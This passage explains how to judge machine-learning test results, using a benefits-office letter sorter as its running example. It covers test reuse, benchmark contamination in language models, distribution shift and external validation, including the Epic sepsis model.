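Here x is a letter, y is the right team and f(x) is the team the model picks. If the sample is random and nobody used it to build the model, the test error equals the expected error on average, which makes it an "unbiased estimate", in the words of Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Such a sample has the right mix of situations and the right success rates, apart from luck, so both sums in the formula for T − E are zero on average. (The test still has to count the outcome the office cares about.)

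A model overfits when it learns coincidences in its training examples, so that its error on them is lower than its expected error on new examples from the same source. A program that only stored each training letter with its team would make no mistakes on those letters but might be useless on the next day's letters.

Digit recognition provides an early example of training and test data from different sources. NIST collected handwritten digits for training from Census Bureau employees and digits for testing from high-school students. MNIST, which became the standard set of digits, mixes both groups' digits in its training set and its test set, so the two sets have the same source. This made MNIST a fair test of performance on more digits of the same kind. How well a model trained on one group's handwriting performs on another's is a question about performance in new settings.

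The independence of test examples is easier to overlook. Suppose 2,000 test letters come from 500 claimants who wrote four each, and the sorter tends to succeed or fail on all the letters from one person. With a correlation of 0.5 between letters from the same claimant, the sample carries about as much information as 800 independent letters. And if some of a claimant's letters are in the training data and others in the test, the sorter may rely on a reference number that would not help with anyone else's letters. The developer should therefore put all of one person's letters on the same side of the split. Woody Bledsoe did this around 1960, in what may have been the first use of separate training and test data. He had characters handwritten by 50 people, and he trained on the characters from 40 of them and tested on those from the other ten.

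### How precise a test of 2,000 letters is

Suppose the developer draws 2,000 independent letters at random and the sorter gets 1,926 of them right, or 96.3%. Another 2,000 letters would give a slightly different score. If the true success rate is E, scores on samples of n letters scatter around it with a standard deviation of √(E(1 − E)/n), which is about 0.42 percentage points here. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate, so the margin is ±0.8 points and the 95% interval runs from 95.5% to 97.1%. If the developer drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

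The office's 95% threshold lies just below this interval. With 500 letters, the same score would have a margin of ±1.7 points, and the office could not be confident that the sorter passes. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many letters.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a cruder margin:

P(|T − E| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

The left side is the chance that the test score T differs from the true rate E by t or more. If we set the right side to 5% and solve for t, we get √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)), or ±3.0 points for 2,000 letters. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee for held-out tests this way, treating the trained model as fixed so that its errors on the test cases are independent draws.

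The inequality gives a wider margin because it assumes only that outcomes are independent and lie between 0 and 1. It therefore has to cover a model that is right half the time, whose scores vary most from sample to sample. The inequality holds for samples of any size, whereas the ±0.8 relies on an approximation that works well for 2,000 letters but badly for twenty. For a single model and a large sample, the office should use ±0.8.

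Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when the developer has many candidates. Suppose the developer trains 100 versions of the sorter, tests them all on the same 2,000 letters and offers the office the one with the highest score. That version is probably good, but its score is probably inflated by luck. If all 100 versions had a true success rate of 96.3% and made their mistakes independently of one another, the highest score would be about 97.3%, one percentage point too high.

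To allow for this, the developer needs a margin that holds for all 100 scores at once. The chance that at least one score misses by t is at most 100 times the chance that a given one does (the union bound). To keep the total chance within 5%, each score may have only a 0.05% chance of missing, and the margin becomes √(ln(2 × 100/0.05)/2n), or ±4.6 points. The margin grows slowly because the number of candidates is inside a logarithm, so 10,000 candidates would raise it only to ±5.7 points.

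With a margin of ±4.6 points, a score of 96.3% could mean a true rate as low as 91.7%, so it can't show whether the system meets a 95% threshold. The developer can avoid this by choosing the best version on validation data and testing only that version on 2,000 fresh letters, which brings the margin back to ±0.8 points.

### Reusing the same test

The calculation for 100 candidates assumes that the developer chose all of them before seeing any scores. But developers usually test a version, look at the score, change something and test again. By the 37th version, the test letters have influenced the design, even though no version was trained on them.

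Hardt and Recht show that in the worst case the error from this can grow much faster, in proportion to √(k/n) instead of √(log k/n), where k is the number of versions and n is the number of test questions. They describe a simple way to produce such an error. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions and a developer submits 1,000 programs that guess at random. About half will score above 50% by luck. If the developer keeps those and answers each question by their majority vote, the combined answers will score about 65% on this test but about 50% on any new one.

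Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that such attacks can achieve less when each question has more possible answers, so a sorter that chooses among twenty teams is safer than one that only marks letters as urgent or not. They also found little concrete evidence of serious overfitting from reuse in popular benchmarks with many classes. In competitions on the platform Kaggle, participants see their scores on one test throughout, and the organisers decide the final ranking on another, which they use only once. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the two rankings in more than 100 of these competitions and also found little sign of substantial overfitting.

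One likely reason is that real models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that models agree in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. A hundred models that fail on mostly the same letters provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a lucky score. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, so small lucky gains have less influence on later work. An algorithm called the Ladder makes this a rule by reporting a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. The benefits office could do the same for a vendor, reporting a new score only when a version improves on the previous best by at least a point.

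### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The best-known check on the effects of reusing a test set comes from image recognition. ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten, had each guided research for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals and hired crowd workers to check them under the original instructions. They then ran models from a decade of research on the new test sets, which had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

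Every model was less accurate on the new test data, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and a linear fit predicted each model's new accuracy well from its original accuracy.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. Chance could not account for it, because 10,000 images give a margin of about one point. The newest models lost less than older ones, whereas overuse of the old test should have made them lose the most, since their developers had had the longest time to adapt to it. Each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Reuse might still have added a similar amount to every model's drop, which this comparison would not detect. The remaining explanation was that the new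 images differed from the old ones.

An experiment supports that explanation. The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs and removed wrongly labelled images from each. The versions differed in how many crowd workers, on average, had picked an image as an example of its category.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
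|---|---|
| 93% | +2.1 points |
| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 73% | −11.8 points |

Changing one detail of the selection procedure moved accuracy by 14 points, about as much as accuracy varied across nearly all the neural networks in the study. The original test's images averaged 71% on this measure, so the measure alone does not explain why the closest match was so much harder. The researchers could not say what made the images difficult.

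The same thing could easily happen in the benefits office if the clerk who collects the test letters leaves out those that take her too long to classify. The test letters would all be genuine and correctly labelled, but they would be easier to classify than the letters the office receives. Choosing the test letters at random from the scanner's log would prevent this.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

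For language models, the larger source is often hypothetical. Experts write the questions in a science benchmark rather than drawing them at random from all science questions. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) therefore separate two quantities that evaluators tend to confuse: benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in a benchmark, and generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to them.

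The sorter gives a letter the same label every time, so its benchmark accuracy on the 2,000 test letters is exactly 96.3%. The ±0.8-point margin applies to its generalised accuracy. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so even its benchmark accuracy is uncertain. More tries reduce that uncertainty, but they reduce the uncertainty in generalised accuracy much less. If a model always gets 160 of 200 questions right and always fails on the other 40, its accuracy on new questions will still have a margin of ±5.5 points after a thousand tries, because the test contains only 200 questions.

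Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model, a technique that other fields have long used. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a − d

where P is the chance of a right answer. A model with ability 2 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 2. The analyst fits all the abilities and difficulties together, usually assuming that difficulties follow a bell curve, and then averages P over that curve to estimate performance on similar questions. The margins shrink because every AI model's answers help to show how hard each question is.

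The researchers applied this to 22 language models and three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, describes the results for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracy figures but different margins of error. The usual calculation, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, made the margins for benchmark accuracy much too wide. It was valid for generalised accuracy, but repeated tries narrowed the margins, and the mixed model narrowed them further. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when the evidence doesn't show which would do better on similar new questions.

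The mixed model also shows that chemistry was especially hard for the 22 models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. On BIG-Bench Hard, the models in one comparison averaged about 83% on both a task about reading tables and a task about judging logical arguments. Their performance varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated attempts at the same question on the logical argument task.

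The narrower margins depend on more assumptions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compared six language models and concluded that a mixed model can change which claims about rankings to believe if the analyst specifies it correctly, which proved difficult on the first attempt. What counts as a "similar" question is also unclear. The rebuilt ImageNet images were similar by any ordinary standard, yet scores fell by far more than a statistical margin would have allowed. One of the three benchmarks, GPQA, is also much less useful for comparing the newest models because it is now "clearly saturated", according to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026).

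### When the training data includes much of the internet

A developer who trains a sorter on old letters knows which letters the model has seen. But language models train on enormous collections of web pages, and many benchmarks are on the web, so a test question may be in the training data even if nobody put it there deliberately. This is called contamination, and it means the test question is no longer unseen. The training data may contain an exact copy of the question with its answer, a paraphrase, or a forum discussion of the solution.

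A test can include material the model has already seen and still be a fair measure of its performance in use. Advice charities publish template letters for people who want to appeal against a decision, and a language model has probably seen many of them. If letters based on these templates make up a tenth of the test and a tenth of next month's post, the model's familiarity with them will remain an advantage in use. Familiarity with an exam question gives little such advantage, because users will hardly ever ask that question again.

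Researchers with access to a model's training data can check for contamination by searching it for the test questions, although *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) points out that a search for matching words misses paraphrases. Without access, they can check whether the model predicts the text of a test suspiciously well, whether it can complete a question from its first half, or whether it does worse on newly written questions of the same type. They can also compare results on questions from before and after the model's training data ends. Most of these signs are ambiguous. A model may predict a question well because the wording is conventional, and the new questions may be harder.

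*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) used a more direct method on four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the right answers, although none of those questions were in the input. One reproduced a programming problem, including the misspelling "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced its full text and reference answer, ignoring only differences in capitalization and spacing.

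Leakage varied widely among the 20 benchmarks and four models. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85.4% of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80.1% of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, 0% and 0.8%, respectively. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

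| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last when leaked questions are marked wrong, but this adjustment is probably too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. On GSM8K, for example, the adjustment cuts ERNIE's score from 91.2% to 17.2%. But only 19.9% of the questions had not leaked, so ERNIE answered about 86% of those correctly. It may be good at school mathematics, or it may have memorised those questions too without writing them out. The results therefore show that the tests leaked into the training data, but not how well ERNIE would have scored without the leak.

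The same researchers also found signs of contamination in fully trained models. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, scores each task with tests that the agent cannot see. One task asks for a piece of music in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't specify vocal ranges, but its hidden tests check for them. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, its list included all four ranges. While solving tasks normally, it mentioned hidden requirements in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate.

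Another experiment tested models on versions of 89 programming tasks with slightly changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the originals to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker evidence of overfitting to the original tasks, because the changed tasks may simply be harder.

Contamination also affected earlier models. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites earlier findings that over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks were contaminated for GPT-3 in 2020, as was over 16% of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, for Llama 2 in 2023. Researchers used different definitions of contamination, so these figures do not show a trend.

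### Keeping test questions unseen

Once a model has trained on a test, an evaluator may be able to detect the contamination but cannot undo it, as *M-GATE* (2026) notes. M-GATE, a benchmark for language and translation skills, therefore publishes only its scores and some sample questions, so outsiders can't check the full set of questions or repeat the test. Secrecy can also fail, because testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the questions there. Keeping a test private also doesn't solve the problem of reuse if a developer takes it repeatedly.

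Another option is to keep writing new questions. *Uncheatable Eval* instead measures how well base models predict newly published text, which requires no written questions or answers. Its results tend to agree with scores on knowledge, programming and mathematics benchmarks, but predicting text well is only a proxy for doing what a user wants. Tests that change every month also vary in difficulty, so an evaluator comparing a March score with a September one should run both models on the same questions.

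In blind evaluation, an independent body holds the data and runs the test. NIST began such a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers and other experts can contribute original datasets, and developers can voluntarily submit models without getting access to the data. The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST warns against assuming that performance on the few early datasets predicts performance in all real applications.

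The benefits office has an advantage over people who write public benchmarks because it receives new, private test material every morning. Letters that arrived after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data, unless the office has since sent them to a supplier that trains on its customers' files.

### Rankings and absolute levels

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that benchmarks have been successful because they rank models reliably, even though the scores themselves do not carry over to other data. The ImageNet result, with its lower scores and almost unchanged order, is part of his argument. The rankings stayed reliable even though researchers broke the statistical rule against reusing test data. The order of models on ImageNet also largely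 matches their order on many other datasets. It even held on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible, when its creators retrained the main models on it from scratch.

Absolute scores can be too high because of contamination or too low because of faulty questions. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), physicists checked answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong and found that most of the supposed errors came from wrong reference solutions, unclear questions or bad grading. After they corrected or removed the faulty items, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Part of that rise may come from dropping questions, since the corrected score covers only those that remained.

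For language models, Hardt considers rankings less secure as well. Most ImageNet competitors trained on the same data, but each developer of a language model now chooses its own, so a weaker model may rank higher because it was trained more on the type of task in the test. Hardt's remedy is to train every model briefly on the same relevant examples before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) objects that, for reasoning tasks, the result depends heavily on which examples the evaluator picks, and proposes a method that needs no separate training set. A buyer such as the benefits office should compare models in the form it plans to use, either as sold or after training on its own letters.

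Hardt points out that when a benchmark ranks models by combining many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the top ones, because their ranks depend on which other models are included. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement between safety benchmarks, which suggests that a ranking on one test of a broad concept may not hold on another.

Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not show whether a sorter meets the benefits office's 95% threshold. One model in Recht and colleagues' study kept almost the same rank on the new CIFAR-10 test, but its score fell from 95.9% to 89.7%. It would have met a 95% requirement on the old test and missed it by more than five points on the new one. The straight-line relationship between old and new scores doesn't solve this problem, because fitting the line requires testing several models on the new data first.

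Even when models keep the same ranking among themselves, their ranking relative to people may change. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for the models as on the old ones. A sorter that narrowly beats the clerks on an easy set of letters could therefore lose to them on a slightly harder set, while still outperforming every rival product.

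The office can still save work by using a public ranking to narrow twenty products to three. It can then test those three on 2,000 letters drawn at random from its own recent post. Because the office is picking the best of three, the margin of error widens from ±0.8 to about ±1.0 points, so a winner that scores 96.3% would still clear the 95% threshold. At half a minute a letter, labelling takes about 17 hours, or 34 if two clerks label the letters independently to catch each other's mistakes.

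## Performance in new places and with new populations

The benefits office tested its sorter on its own letters, so the result applies to that office. Suppose a benefits office in another town hears about the 96.3% and buys the same sorter. Different people write to it about different problems, and its staff may divide the work differently. The test letters are not a random sample of the letters the sorter will receive there, so how well the original result predicts its performance depends on how the two offices differ.

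### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be a letter and y the team that should get it. The post an office receives follows a distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of letter and right team. There are two ways to split it:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines covariate shift, label shift and concept shift using four probabilities. Here p(x) is how often letter x occurs, and p(y | x) is the chance that team y is the right one for it. Team y's share of the post is p(y), and p(x | y) is how often letter x occurs among that team's letters.

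In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the relationship between inputs and correct outputs, p(y | x), stays the same. The second office gets more handwritten letters, but a letter about a leaking roof still belongs to the housing team, whether it is handwritten or typed. The sorter may make more mistakes there because handwriting is harder to read.

In label shift, the proportions of the right answers, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x | y), stays the same. If the second town has a housing shortage, the housing team gets a larger share of the post, but its letters look like housing letters anywhere. This matters most for ambiguous letters. Suppose a certain wording is twice as likely in a disability letter as in a housing letter. If the two teams get equal numbers of letters, as in the first office, the odds are 2 to 1 that a letter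 with that wording belongs to disability. If housing gets four times as many letters as disability, the odds are 2 to 4, and housing is the better guess. A sorter from the first office will still choose disability. If the sorter produces reliable probabilities, the developer can correct this by multiplying each team's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1.

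In concept shift, the relation between input and right answer, p(y | x), changes. Suppose the second office lets its housing team decide appeals about housing. The same letter then has a different right answer, and a sorter that reads it perfectly will still send it to the wrong team. If such appeals are 3% of the post, they can lower accuracy by nearly three percentage points. Counting the incoming letters would not reveal this problem, because the letters look the same, so somebody has to ask the second office's staff which team handles them.

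A move to a new place usually involves some of each, and so can drift at a single office.

### What the first office's results predict for the second

The second office's post is 60% typed, 38% handwritten and 2% urgent. If the sorter's success on each type stays the same, we can calculate its effectiveness there by putting these shares into the original formula.

| Situation | Success, g | Share in first office | p × g | Share in second office | p × g |
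|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 98% | 90% | 88.2% | 60% | 58.8% |
| Handwritten | 80% | 9% | 7.2% | 38% | 30.4% |
| Urgent | 90% | 1% | 0.9% | 2% | 1.8% |
| All | | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 91.0% |

E falls from 96.3% to 91.0%, although the model is unchanged. If the second office also receives 10,000 letters a month, the sorter missorts 900 of them instead of 370, and 760 of the 900 are handwritten. The sorter, which passed the first office's 95% threshold, would fall four points short of it at the second.

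The second office can calculate this without testing the sorter, by counting how many letters of each type are in its post. This method, called reweighting, works if the sorter's success rate for each type is the same in both places and the original test included every type.

Success within a type can easily differ between offices. In the first office, two thirds of the handwritten letters are in a clear hand, with 90% success, and one third are in a poor hand, with 60%. If these proportions are reversed in the second office, success on handwritten letters is 70% and E is 87.2%, almost four points below the prediction. The office could fix this by counting clear and poor handwriting separately, but only if someone suspects that legibility differs.

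Reweighting can't help with a type that nobody tested. Suppose 5% of the second office's letters are in a language that wasn't in the test, and the rest are as in the table. The sorter might get all of the letters in that language right or none of them, so E could be anywhere from about 86% to 91%.

Even when both conditions hold, the prediction is less precise than the original result. A random test of 2,000 letters at the first office includes about 180 handwritten ones. These carry 9% of the weight in the first office's result but 38% in the prediction for the second office, so sampling error among them affects the prediction about four times as much. The margin of error grows from ±0.8 to ±2.3 points. Testing the sorter on 500 letters from the second office would give a margin of ±2.5 points without assuming that success rates are stable. A clerk could label those letters in about four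 hours, at half a minute each, so relying on reweighting alone is hard to justify.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Success rates often change between places because of shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training setting but not elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* describes a model that learns from photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, and may then treat any animal on grass as a cow. In the first benefits office, a local charity might help people only with appeals, so its letterhead would almost always indicate an appeal. If the charity's branch in the second town mostly helps tenants, a sorter that learned to rely on the letterhead will send their letters to the wrong team.

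A held-out test doesn't expose a shortcut. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) point out in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that randomly dividing one dataset into training and test samples can preserve the same artefact in both. Overfitting lowers the score on the held-out test, whereas a shortcut such as the charity's letterhead raises it.

A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how misleading accuracy in the training setting can be. Each example had a shape, which was enough for about 85% accuracy, and a colour that matched the right answer with a chosen probability. In the new setting, the colour mismatched the answer as often as it had matched it in training. When the colour matched 98% of the time in training, an ordinary model reached nearly 99% accuracy in training and 14% in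 the new setting. A model that used only the shape stayed near 85% in both. Comparing the two models only on data from the training setting would have favoured the one that failed in the new setting.

Complete reversal is the worst case, but weaker shortcuts also do damage. Trucks and buses in driving photographs are mostly white. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised the measured accuracy for trucks by 4.2% but lowered the score for trucks on unbiased images by 21%.

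Two models can get the same answers right for different reasons, so a test score doesn't determine how a model will behave elsewhere. This is called underspecification. For example, two sorters might both score 96.3% at the first office, one by recognising what an appeal says and the other by recognising the letterhead.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports an extreme case in medical images. The researchers trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from another, where staff stained and photographed the tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The variation remained high when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Adding strongly altered copies of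 the training images reduced the variation considerably but did not remove it. A buyer could not have used the equal scores to choose between these models and would have needed to test them on data from another hospital.

### External validation and the sepsis model

External validation tests a system at sites that took no part in its development. Medicine has the most experience with it, and drops in performance are common enough that *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls them an expected consequence of dataset shift. The size of the drop varies a lot. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed six studies, and performance was lower at outside sites in all of them. One system's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 91.1%. Another, tested on older trauma patients, still found 86% of cases but correctly cleared only 70% of people without the condition,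 down from 94%.

The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It gives every patient a continually updated risk score. A common measure for such scores is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

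*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

The lower figure reflects a different way of measuring accuracy as well as a new hospital. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the official one and left out scores from after a clinician had already acted. Epic had therefore measured how well the model agreed with what doctors already suspected,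 which is easier and much less useful to a hospital. Nobody has measured how much of the difference is due to the definition and how much to the new hospital.

Later validations confirm the lower level of performance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results for the sepsis model from 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 0.70. That interval is for the average site, and individual hospitals can fall well outside it. Within a single network of nine hospitals, results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The standard deviation across the 11 sites is about 0.06, so the AUROC at a twelfth hospital could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. Testing more patients at the same sites would not narrow that range.

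Some models lose less. Epic's deterioration index, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care or die, averaged 0.79 at outside sites, against 0.80 in Epic's own tests. Its index for identifying patients who may be near the end of life averaged 0.76, against 0.89. All of these models came from the same company and ran in the same kind of software, so how well one of a vendor's products performs is a poor predictor of how well another will.

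Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems that were already using it. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

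| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its results roughly matched or exceeded Epic's own range of 0.83 to 0.86. But a hospital could not safely copy another's cut-off. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it used Emory's cut-off of 37, and Emory would get many more false alarms if it used Michigan's cut-off of 14.

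Label shift also changes the share of flagged patients who have sepsis. MetroHealth's model flags about 4% of patients without sepsis. If it kept that error rate and still caught 60% of cases, but sepsis were as common as in Oregon, about half the flagged patients would have it instead of a fifth. Label shift doesn't explain the differences in AUROC, because AUROC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above a patient without it, regardless of how many patients are in each group. Wong and colleagues suggest that the kind of patient matters. The model did worse at the two health systems that each consist of a single specialist centre, where a smaller share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department.

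These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, which removed 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. Every site had adjusted the model to its own data beforehand, so the study doesn't show how the model would perform as supplied by the vendor. It is still the right comparison for a hospital that plans to make the same adjustment. The second benefits office could likewise train the sorter further on some of its own old letters and then test it on others.

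### When better at home means better elsewhere

There is good evidence that comparing systems on data from the old setting is still useful, even though external tests are important. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test, the models' scores fell but their ranking hardly changed. Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in larger changes of setting, using more than 3,000 trained models. In one task, models trained to classify satellite images were tested on images from later years. In another, models identified animals in photographs from camera traps in new locations.

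For each model, the researchers plotted accuracy in the old setting against accuracy in the new one, on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The points lay close to a straight line. For satellite images, the line accounted for 98% of the variation in the new accuracy. Increasing model size, training time or the amount of data from the old setting moved models along the line but not off it. Accuracy in the two settings was not equal along this line, so a developer could expect a model that did better in the old setting to do better in the new one, but not to be equally accurate in both.

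Accuracy in the old setting was a much weaker guide to accuracy in the new one for the tumour images and for photographs with certain artificial distortions. For the camera traps, the line accounted for 88% of the variation among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 54% among models trained on the animal photographs alone.

An average can also hide groups of cases in which models with higher accuracy in the old setting have lower accuracy in the new one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using images from four sources, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the new images, the models' accuracy in the old and new settings had a correlation of 0.86. An algorithm then searched for images on which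 the models that were more accurate in the old setting did worse. It found 55,000, or 77% of the total, and the correlation on those images was −0.60.

Both correlations can be true because the remaining images raise the average. Suppose a new version of a model loses one point on 77% of the images and gains ten on the other 23%. Its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points, even though it has become worse for most patients. In the study, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining and on those with an enlarged central chest area. A clinic that mainly treats such patients could get worse results with the higher-scoring model.

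Searching thousands of images makes a bad result easier to find, so the researchers used separate models for the search and for the final figures. Random subsets of images still showed a strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. However, the search shows only that such a group exists within the new data, and no real hospital's patients will match it exactly. In a set of drawings and photographs, the comparable group made up just 6% of the images.

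*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further, arguing that benchmarks show the straight-line relation because they leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. This seems a fair criticism of using the line as evidence that shortcuts are rare. It matters less to a buyer who only wants a shortlist, though the buyer should still check performance separately for each group it cares about.

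### Larger and more broadly trained models

Broad training should reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. A sorter trained on data from 200 offices could hardly rely on one charity's letterhead, because the letterhead wouldn't help with the other 199. Developers train large models on data from so many sources that a new setting may differ little from the training data.

Some recent results support this. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) analyses language models that pick up a task from examples in their input. The researchers prove that the shift a simplified model can tolerate grows with the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity allows twice the shift. The number of examples required grows with the square of the shift. Tests on 21 existing models from five families broadly agreed with the theory, though extra depth brought diminishing returns. *Deep learning models for acute kidney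 injury prediction* found that the advantage of deep neural networks over simpler methods was largest at outside hospitals. On one outside dataset, the networks reached an AUROC of about 0.96 for immediate prediction, against 0.63 and 0.69 for the simpler methods. That study is evidence for more complex models, but not for broader training.

Newer models may also be better at indicating when their answers are likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image models became overconfident on distorted or unusually difficult photographs, while the confidence of newer ones stayed much closer to their accuracy. In the second office, a well-calibrated sorter would make more mistakes than in the first, but it would also flag more letters for a clerk.

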